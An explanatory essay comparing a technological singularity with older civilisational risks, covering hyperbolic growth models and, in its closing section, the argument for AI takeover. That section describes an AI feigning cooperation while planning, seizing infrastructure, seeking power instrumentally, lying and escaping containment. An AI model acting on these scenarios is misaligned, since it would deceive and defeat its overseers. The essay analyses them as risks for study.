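# The singularity as a possible cause of civilisational rupture, compared with war, pandemic and ecological failure

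## What "singularity" and "end of civilisation" mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that earlier trends and institutions no longer guide what follows. Most versions of the idea trace the change to superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers expect such a system to bring great wealth and long life. Others fear that it would end human self-government, or the human species. Nuclear war, pandemic disease and the failure of the natural systems that feed people are older fears of the same scale. Comparing them with a singularity is difficult because nobody has observed a superintelligence, whereas many plagues and wars are on record, and because "singularity" and "the end of civilisation" each have several meanings.

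People have recently begun to use the term "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity. He also described the change as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point, but in mathematics a steady exponential has no singularity.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

An equation has a finite-time singularity if its value goes to infinity at a definite date. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every ten years, becomes enormous but is still finite on any date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), the total time never exceeds twenty years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into twenty years, and the equation has no finite value at year twenty. Heinz von Foerster's equation for world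 population is the famous example. Since no real population or economy becomes infinite, the date shows only that the equation must have stopped describing the world by then. This is compatible with collapse, levelling off or some new kind of growth.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. The mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth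 century, but nobody did. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, he opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Good's reasoning supports the existence of a loop but does not establish its speed. If each generation of machines makes half the percentage gain of the one before (50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5), capability levels off at about 2.4 times its starting value. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce exponential growth. For capability to become infinite by a definite date, the intervals would also have to shrink quickly. An intelligence explosion could therefore occur without a finite-time singularity. A curve with such a singularity could also fit past data in which intelligent machines played no part.

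Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge cited an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the physicist Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann had said that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching a "singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. He listed four ways to reach it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

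A failure of prediction is a different thing from a prediction of disaster. If the old models stop working, they stop working for optimists and pessimists alike, and Vinge conceded that he had only analogies to offer for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humans over other animals. He also described how the whole thing might fail to happen. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. (He came back to futures without a singularity in a set of scenarios in 2007.)

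Speed matters, though perhaps less than the usual vocabulary implies. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes quickly from human level to superintelligence, from a more gradual "soft takeoff", and reserves the phrase "major rupture in the fabric of history" for the hard kind. A historian looking back over two centuries might draw the line elsewhere, because institutions can break down permanently over decades as well as over weeks.

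### What could end

Five outcomes recur in the literature, and writers often run them together.

| Outcome | What people lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of civil order | Enforced law, supplies of essentials and accepted authority, in some place and for some time | The knowledge and the officials needed to restore them |
| Collapse of one society | Most of its organisation, production and technology, for a long time | Other societies, which may help or take over |
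| Global civilisational collapse | The same things, nearly everywhere | Survivors, possibly billions of them |
| Permanent disempowerment | Influence over the course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it | Life, health and even wealth |
| Extinction | Everything | No living humans |

The table ranks outcomes by severity, but one outcome does not automatically lead to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper that estimates no probabilities, stresses this point. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every global institution would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore needs more than evidence that it could cause severe disruption.

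Permanent disempowerment does not fit on a single scale of severity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future along three dimensions: whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity they have, and how much meaningful influence they keep. A society could do well on the first two and have no influence left. People might hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each time for a good reason, until the institutions they once used to contest and reverse decisions no longer work, even though ministers still sign documents. This process is called gradual disempowerment. The loss is permanent only if there is no realistic way to reverse it, and that condition is hard to meet because people delegate constantly and usually keep the power to stop.

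In such a society the police still answer calls, food reaches the shops and most people obey the law, so everyday civil order has survived. But the inhabitants no longer govern themselves. That is enough for a civilisational rupture, which means a lasting break in the institutions of self-government, with or without mass death. Vinge had something like this in mind when he wrote that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and asked his readers to think of how people treat animals.

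Order can also outlast prosperity. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In the milder of his two endings, the world is ruined but governments survive by confiscating glass and executing offenders on the spot, while people abandon the cities and do without electricity. In the worse one, law breaks down entirely and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Ranking scenarios by death toll alone would miss how these endings differ in who rules and how, and would miss the rich, disempowered society completely.

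The omission has a simple arithmetical form. Existential catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, so it covers permanent disempowerment and any global collapse from which recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki split its probability into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

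Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If we use invented figures of 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe and 90 per cent for Q, the first part is 1 per cent. Treating that as the total risk of a permanent endpoint assumes that the second part is zero, meaning that people cannot lose control of their future without such a catastrophe.

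### Where to set the bar

Bostrom gives the best-known numerical definition of a disaster short of extinction. He defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion of today's eight billion people), or as a fall of more than 50 per cent in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the combined share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The Black Death, which killed about a tenth of humanity on one common estimate, was also below the mortality threshold.

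He set the threshold there because he is asking what could justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or world government, and he reasons that people who dislike such measures would accept them to prevent something well short of extinction. The numbers suit that purpose but don't mark a natural boundary.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask which functions a society has lost, how far, and what would count as restoring them, rather than proposing a universal threshold for collapse. Two catastrophes with the same losses can lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge and coordination intact and the other destroys them. In the introduction to *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a survey of the field, Beard, Rees and colleagues list three tests in use for a global catastrophe: a disaster beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control, a large and sudden fall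 in population, and the failure of critical global systems. The review *Extinction of the human species* says that such risks "lack a single crisp definition". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk sets the bar unnecessarily high because it leaves out planet-wide suffering that people survive.

Each camp is right about some scenarios. Models of nuclear war and pandemics estimate deaths and lost output, so a threshold in those units lets a reader check whether a modelled disaster is as large as its author claims. Without a threshold, "collapse" can mean almost anything. But a threshold in deaths and lost output would not cover a country that grows richer under rulers its people can no longer remove or instruct, which is one of the outcomes people fear from superintelligence.

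### Dangers that accumulate and dangers met once

The comparison depends on how the probability of each danger builds up over time, as well as on its severity. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, the distinction between state risks and step risks comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, such as the risk of an asteroid strike on a planet without defences. A step risk is incurred once, in passing through a transition.

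Let h be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, the same every year. The chance of catastrophe within n years is then

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 0.1 per cent, the chance of disaster over one century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, and over two centuries it is about 18 per cent. If h is 1 per cent, the chance over one century is about 63 per cent. A single transition with a 10 per cent chance of disaster carries the same risk whether people make it in 2030 or in 2090, and none afterwards. Over one century, that risk is nearly the same size as a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent. But a state risk gives people a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while for a step risk, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delay.

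Delay reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make superintelligence safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent step risk and, if it went well, would abolish a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting twenty years would add about 2 per cent in accumulated state risk. The total risk would still fall if safety work in those years brought the step risk below about 8.2 per cent.

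AI may not belong on the "step" side, although the entry counts it among the dangers that can plausibly be viewed this way. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but the danger from them outlasted it and still rises and falls with politics. AI could follow the same pattern if each year of running increasingly capable systems carried a new chance of losing control of them. The step model fits best if somebody solves the control problem once and the solution lasts.

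### Four trajectories and five questions

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, classifies possible futures in a way that covers both the singularity and older fears such as war, pandemic and ecological failure. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that Baum directs, summarises the four types. In status quo trajectories civilisation stays about the same, in catastrophe trajectories it collapses, in technological transformation trajectories a radical technology changes it fundamentally, and in astronomical trajectories it expands beyond the Earth. Baum and his co-authors judged that the status quo is unlikely to persist over the long term, so avoiding a risky transformation would seldom leave civilisation safely as it is.

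The singularity does not fit neatly into one category of the scheme. It is a technological transformation by definition, but it could also cause a catastrophe or might make interstellar expansion possible. Permanent human disempowerment is hard to class as a catastrophe, because it need not involve any collapse, but it is also awkward to group with the beneficial transformations. The difficulty is partly one of values, since people would disagree about whether civilisation had survived if machines or altered humans carried it on. In Vinge's most hopeful version, humans would become their own successors.

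Sorting scenarios into types is therefore less useful than asking the same five questions about each, whether it is a superintelligence, a nuclear war, a pandemic or an ecological failure.

1. How fast does it come? A nuclear exchange could run its course in hours and ecological decline takes decades. For AI the answer is itself in dispute, between a hard and a soft takeoff.
2. What warning is there? Vinge expected early symptoms, such as automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs, but he thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even by the researchers involved.
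3. What does it destroy? Lives, buildings, harvests, knowledge and the authority of governments are separate losses, and a scenario can involve some of them without the others.
4. Who is left in charge? After a war or a plague the answer is some group of people, however brutal or incompetent. After a loss of control over AI it may be nobody human.
5. Is recovery possible? Failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent, and recovery can bring the danger back. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, survivors who learned once more to make sheet glass and electric current would also have relearned how to make the bomb.

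## Growth models that reach infinity in finite time

A small change to the equation for compound interest is enough to produce a singularity. Let N be the size of whatever is growing, such as a population or an economy, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dN/dt = c × Nᵖ

where dN/dt is the amount added per year and c is a constant. If p equals 1, N grows by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If p equals 2, the percentage rises in step with N, so a population that has doubled also grows at twice the percentage rate.

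The infinity is easiest to see through 1/N. When p equals 2, 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year. Anything that does so reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. For other values of p above 1, the quantity that falls steadily is 1/N^(p−1), and a population that starts at size N₀ reaches infinity after T years, where

T = 1 / [(p − 1) × c × N₀^(p−1)]

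If N starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 per cent a year, exponential growth (p = 1) brings it to about 2.7 after a century. With the same start and p = 2, the first doubling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so N becomes infinite at year 100. With p = 1.1, N becomes infinite at year 1,000. Any p above 1 produces a singularity, but a small error in p can move its date by centuries.

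### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous such date came from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity acts almost as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth would rise with its numbers. The paper contrasted this with the usual assumption of population biology, that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food until their numbers level off.

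To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. A profile in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek and mentions that von Foerster performed magic in his youth. The joke did not travel well. Two weeks after the paper appeared, a magazine ran the story under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (Science News, 1960).

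Von Foerster and his co-authors made a serious case that their forecast was reliable, arguing that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation and that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years. But the 4 per cent measures calendar time. On their curve, humanity would add more people in those last 68 years than in all its earlier history, so the short stretch without data contained nearly all the growth. The curve also fails when extended backwards. As they cheerfully noted, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is much longer than any estimate of the age of the universe.

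Yakovenko and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) give population figures that can be compared with the formula's values. These figures are rounded where neither source gives the exact year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
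| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

For more than a quarter of a century the forecast was, if anything, too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had already peaked, at about 2.1 per cent a year around 1970, whereas the formula needed it to reach 2.5 per cent in 1987, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The population stayed near the curve for another generation because a slowdown in growth takes decades to show in the total.

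Writers therefore disagree about when growth began to diverge from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence within a few years of the paper's publication, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident in the late 1970s, and Yakovenko finds it after 2000. The growth rate is a better guide than the total to when an accelerating trend is ending.

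Birth rates fell for reasons outside the equation. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and the population surges, then birth rates fall too. Parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive, have access to contraception and must pay for years of schooling. Johansen and Sornette set out a model by the economist Michael Kremer that makes the equation's hidden assumption explicit. In this model, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and output per person stays at subsistence. That describes most of history fairly well, but once people took the gains from technology as higher incomes and had smaller families, population growth no longer kept pace with technology.

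When the day came, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), reported a wave of posts on TikTok and X, helped along by the superstition about Friday the 13th and by a Marvel film with "Doomsday" in its title. Ta Nea treated the forecast as refuted, though it wrongly called the growth exponential. The writer of one post it reproduced argued that the forecast had helped to prove itself wrong, because von Foerster and his co-authors had urged people to halve the birth rate and that is roughly what happened. The birth rate did fall, but the post offered no evidence that the paper contributed to this.

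### What follows the curve

Yakovenko refitted the population record using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits only the three centuries from 1700 to 2000. A slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130, fits the millennia before 1700. The switch, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, made the date eleven centuries earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. It also shows that a singularity date can change because of an event that could not have been predicted from the earlier curve.

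For the period after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak. His curve has the population reaching 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falling to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average net loss of about 75 million people a year. He attributes the reversal to the length of a human life, which he thinks limits how fast a population can change, rather than to exhausted resources as in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later than his curve shows, and the steep decline afterwards follows mainly from his choice of a symmetrical curve. Forecasts of decline are also uncertain because, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), a subgroup with even a slightly higher growth rate can dominate the total within a few generations and upset any projection.

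The physicist Sergei Kapitza smoothed the same kind of hyperbola differently, so that the population levels off and stays there. Yakovenko rejects this version because it requires the yearly addition of people to be greatest at the singularity date of 2030, when in fact it peaked decades earlier. This is a good objection, but it relies on what happened as population growth stopped following the hyperbola. Before that, the infinity in the model was no reason to prefer Kapitza's plateau to a peak or a collapse.

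Johansen and Sornette call the infinity a sign of a "change of regime". They concluded that world population, world economic output and several stock-market indices all pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The date is less certain than that range suggests. A simple curve fitted to the population data gave 2078, and curves with the date fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the acceleration. They arrived at 2052 by adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, which improves the fit but also adds adjustable parameters.

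They knew that population growth was already slowing, but answered that in real systems something always stops the acceleration before it reaches infinity. A coin spinning on a table, for example, whirls faster and faster until friction stops it. They suggested that the peak in population growth in 1970 could mean that humanity had entered the transition. This makes the theory hard to test, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown would count in its favour.

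Johansen and Sornette openly say that they are guessing about what comes next. Their gloomy scenario is a severe recession on a dying planet, with terrorism, and with wealthy communities living behind fortifications. In happier ones, industry adapts to ecological limits and people come to value knowledge above material wealth, or humanity settles other planets and begins a new acceleration. The mathematics is the same in every scenario, including the first, in which civil order fails.

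Economic history can be described without a hyperbola. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that a hyperbola steeper than the population curve fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly, but the economist Robin Hanson describes the long record of output as a series of exponential eras. By Hanson's figures, which Hutter (2012) gives in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks machines of superhuman intelligence could bring another jump, to a doubling every month or even every week. Any institution would find growth that fast hard to cope with, even though it would still be exponential.

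### Cities that must keep innovating

A second family of models gives a reason why a singularity might end in collapse. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China. Roads, cables and petrol stations grow more slowly than population, with an exponent of about 0.8. Patents, wages and output grow faster, with exponents of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and so do serious crimes and new AIDS cases. The exponent for patents in the American data was 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many patents, or a fifth more per person.

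Bettencourt and his co-authors then assumed that a city uses its resources first to maintain the people it has, and spends the rest on adding more. If resources rise in proportion to Nᵝ, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × Nᵝ − (R/E) × N

where Y₀ sets the level of resources, R is the yearly cost of maintaining one person and E is the cost of adding one. When β is below 1, growth eventually stops, as it does in an animal's body. When β is above 1, a large enough city has more to spare per head the larger it gets, and its population goes to infinity in finite time. Since resources are limited, no city gets there. On the model, a major innovation has to intervene and start a new growth curve, which has its own singularity further on. Because the city is larger at each restart, the next innovation must come sooner, and the penalty for missing it is stagnation or collapse.

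The exponents are well documented, but the growth equation is more doubtful because it applies a pattern found by comparing different cities at one time to the future of a single city. It also assumes that spare resources turn into additional people, the assumption that failed for the world as a whole. Yakovenko also objects that the equation has a threshold below which a population shrinks and above which it explodes, and he sees no such behaviour in the global record.

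Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the argument to the whole planet. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into one virtually connected city, to which the urban exponents would apply. Innovations would then have to arrive faster and faster, until crises came more quickly than a civilisation could innovate, a point they call "asymptotic burnout". A single late innovation would probably cause a regression. The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation sees where it is heading and gives up unlimited growth for stability. Wong and Bartlett offer these two outcomes as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in such an old and large galaxy. Civilisations would either burn out or stop expanding, and in both cases they would be hard to detect.

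In their formula, the interval between deadlines is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With an exponent β of 1.2, the population N must grow 32-fold to halve the interval. A rise in world population from 8 billion to 10 billion would shorten it by about 4 per cent, and if the population stopped growing, the interval would stop shrinking. Burnout could therefore threaten within the foreseeable future only if something other than the human population were growing.

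Wong and Bartlett suggest that artificial agents could raise the exponent, because they might interact with one another almost without limit, whereas people can handle only so many contacts. If the exponent passed 2, they argue, the intervals between restarts would shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, and no civilisation could last beyond that date. The threshold of 2 applies if N grows by a fixed amount from one restart to the next. If N grows by a fixed factor, any exponent above 1 has the same effect. Wong and Bartlett describe the higher exponent as speculative, and they give no measurement of how productivity varies with the number of artificial agents.

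The published comment *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* objects to allowing only two endings and argues for a third, in which civilisations keep growing through periods of reorganisation. Models can also produce collapse without a singularity. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years. Technology in their model grows by a fixed amount each year, far more slowly than in hyperbolic growth, yet civilisations still collapse when they run out of resources or suffer a random disaster, some of them repeatedly. The results depended most on how fast a civilisation used up its resources and how much of them it regained after a collapse. Blanco and colleagues chose these values by reasoning about each scenario, not by measurement, so the simulation can't show how likely collapse is in the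 real world.

### Research that speeds up research

In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) describes population history as heading towards a singularity until population growth slowed. Artificial intelligence might revive the old growth loop, because money could then buy researchers directly, without waiting for people to be born and educated. Whether such a loop would accelerate depends on how much progress a given amount of research yields.

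Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. A common way for economists to write the rate of progress is

dA/dt = B × R^λ × A^φ

where B is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they provide useful tools and negative if the easy discoveries have all gone. With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation reaches infinity only if φ is above 1, a demanding condition.

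Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that doubling A also doubles the effective research effort, since better software gets more work out of the same computers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

This is the equation from the start of the section, with p equal to λ + φ. Research accelerates itself towards a singularity if λ + φ is greater than 1. Johansen and Sornette derived a closely related condition for an economy with a fixed population that reinvests in research equipment. The exponents on existing knowledge and on research capital must add up to more than 1, but neither has to exceed 1 alone.

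Suppose λ = 0.8, φ = 0.4 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If research effort grows in proportion to A, the exponents sum to 1.2. But chip factories, physical experiments and human approval may not speed up with the software. If they limit effort so that it grows only with the square root of A, λ counts for half as much and the sum falls to 0.8, below the borderline value of 1.

| Sum of exponents | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase | Infinity |
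|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

The exponents here are invented. Real values are hard to estimate because most of the historical record comes from research that people did, and the values may change when machines do it. A bottleneck that is unimportant today could also become decisive once everything around it runs faster.

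The table shows why the threshold matters less for civil order than for mathematics. Even below it, technology improves a thousandfold in twenty years. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, the same improvement would take only twenty months. Above the threshold, growth could still hit a physical limit after two or three doublings and disrupt very little. Legislatures and courts have to cope with the changes that arrive in a given year, whether or not the growth curve would eventually have reached infinity.

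### Objections to a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that machine intelligence would run away, though he expected it to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He argued that the shape of a growth curve depends on the units, since exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Whether a measure reaches infinity can also be a matter of units. If a system at level A solves a certain kind of problem with probability 1 − 1/A, an infinite A means only that it solves the problem every time. "A thousandfold increase" therefore has a clear meaning for computing speed but a much less clear one for intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess, so speed alone may not be enough to increase intelligence.

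Walsh considers one of his strongest arguments to be that skill at a task differs from the ability to improve that skill. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, he wrote, but people had made the improvements to deep learning itself. This argument now describes practice less well, because AI laboratories report that their systems lead part of their own research. It still applies to the equation, because AI systems' contributions must speed up progress enough to pass the threshold.

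Walsh argues from diminishing returns that each generation of machines will gain less than the one before, so capability will level off. This argument is easy to overstate, because returns can diminish quickly or slowly. In the worked example, extra researchers and extra knowledge each have diminishing returns, but the two effects reinforce each other, so the process still reaches infinity when effort keeps pace. Walsh's conclusion holds only if returns diminish fast enough to bring the sum below 1. He does cite a reason to expect this, the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge for each further step as they go deeper into a natural system.

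The opposite error is to assume that returns never diminish. Hutter quotes an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of research work. Once AI systems do the work, each doubling halves the time the next one takes, so speed reaches infinity after four years. In the terms used above, the exponents sum to 2. This requires that twice as much research effort produces twice as much progress, and that no doubling is harder than the last.

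Walsh also expects limits, whether from physics or from problems that no computer can solve efficiently, but he concedes that nobody knows how far above human intelligence they lie. Hutter agrees that the laws of physics probably rule out a true infinity, but he thinks the limit is very high because today's computers are far below what matter could support. In one of his scenarios, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, and people outside can only watch something they no longer understand. In another, the machines keep converting more matter into computers, and people must compete for resources with a superior intelligence and can at best flee for a while. This competition could be fatal while every quantity in the model was still finite.

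## The argument for a sudden seizure of control

To seize control suddenly, an AI system would have to overpower governments before they could stop it. The argument that it could do so has four premises: that AI can become far more capable than people, that its goals are likely to differ from ours, that power helps with almost any goal, and that human defences would come too late.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) split a version of it into six steps and assigned a probability to each. The most confident version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on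 Three Unsettled Questions*).

### What a takeover would end

To maintain civil order, a government relies on police and soldiers to carry out its orders and enforce the law, and on workers to run the power grids, ports and payment systems that keep people supplied with essentials. After a takeover, the government would lose its monopoly of force and its command of infrastructure to whoever controlled the machines.

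A sudden seizure of control need not kill many people at first. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as supplying valuable goods and services. In his argument, nearly all of humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, and in their illustrative story the AI starts a pandemic on its way to control.

A takeover could seem sudden to the public even after a long preparation, if the preparation was hidden. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, describes his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force in its own improvement. In the third phase it forms a long-term plan while appearing cooperative, and it acts openly only in the fourth.

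### The four premises

The first premise is that AI capability will not stop at the human level. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, computers took only a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This makes it hard to argue that the human brain marks an upper limit. But Go is a poor guide to how quickly AI would master politics or war, because its rules are fixed and a program can easily play millions of practice games. That speed also depends on whether AI accelerates AI research.

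According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI far short of superintelligence, with the ability of a "moderately genius human", would outcompete humanity because it could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock.

The second premise concerns goals. Here, a system has a goal if its behaviour reliably steers towards some result, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. It needs neither feelings nor, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, hostility. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training with evolution. Ancestors who liked sweet things found more energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet without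 providing energy. A system trained to win people's approval might likewise satisfy that drive in a way nobody wanted, once it had the power to do so.

Kraus points out an obvious weakness in the comparison. AI developers can pause training now and then to run tests and make changes, but no engineer supervised evolution in this way. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a clever machine to be kind. But as Carlsmith observes, intelligence could still be strongly correlated with certain goals in practice. The thesis is therefore not enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires dangerous goals to be very likely and not just possible.

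The third premise, known as instrumental convergence, links goals to power. Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires better technology and more resources. Carlsmith explains that the more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to lead to an outcome it ranks highly. He describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The rewards depended only on who saw whom, yet the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The setting was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour.

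Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes how it could turn out false. For example, an AI that manages an electricity grid might wrongly send all the current to one town, but never consider plans that involve gaining influence over people. Training might produce systems like this, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. He doubts that training such a system would be easy, since it would have to understand how useful influence is and consistently ignore that.

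Carlsmith answers a further objection, that most humans don't pursue power very hard, by noting that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If people hold back largely because power is hard to get, we should expect less restraint from a system that could get it easily.

The fourth premise is that defences would come too late. In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares think that controlling a superintelligence would combine the difficulties of three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when it is out of reach. A runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor can develop faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent opponent looking for a single gap.

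Warnings may come before a seizure of control. Carlsmith expects that weaker systems will lie or break out of contained environments and get caught, and some incidents of 2026 fit that description. But penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will detect, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Societies do sometimes react strongly to warnings, though. Carlsmith notes that a few well-known accidents contributed to a large cut in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

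Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares assume there is, so they expect methods that worked before the break to fail after it. Kraus finds their reasons for assuming a break unclear. If capability grows smoothly, developers could use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe.

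### Six steps and their probabilities

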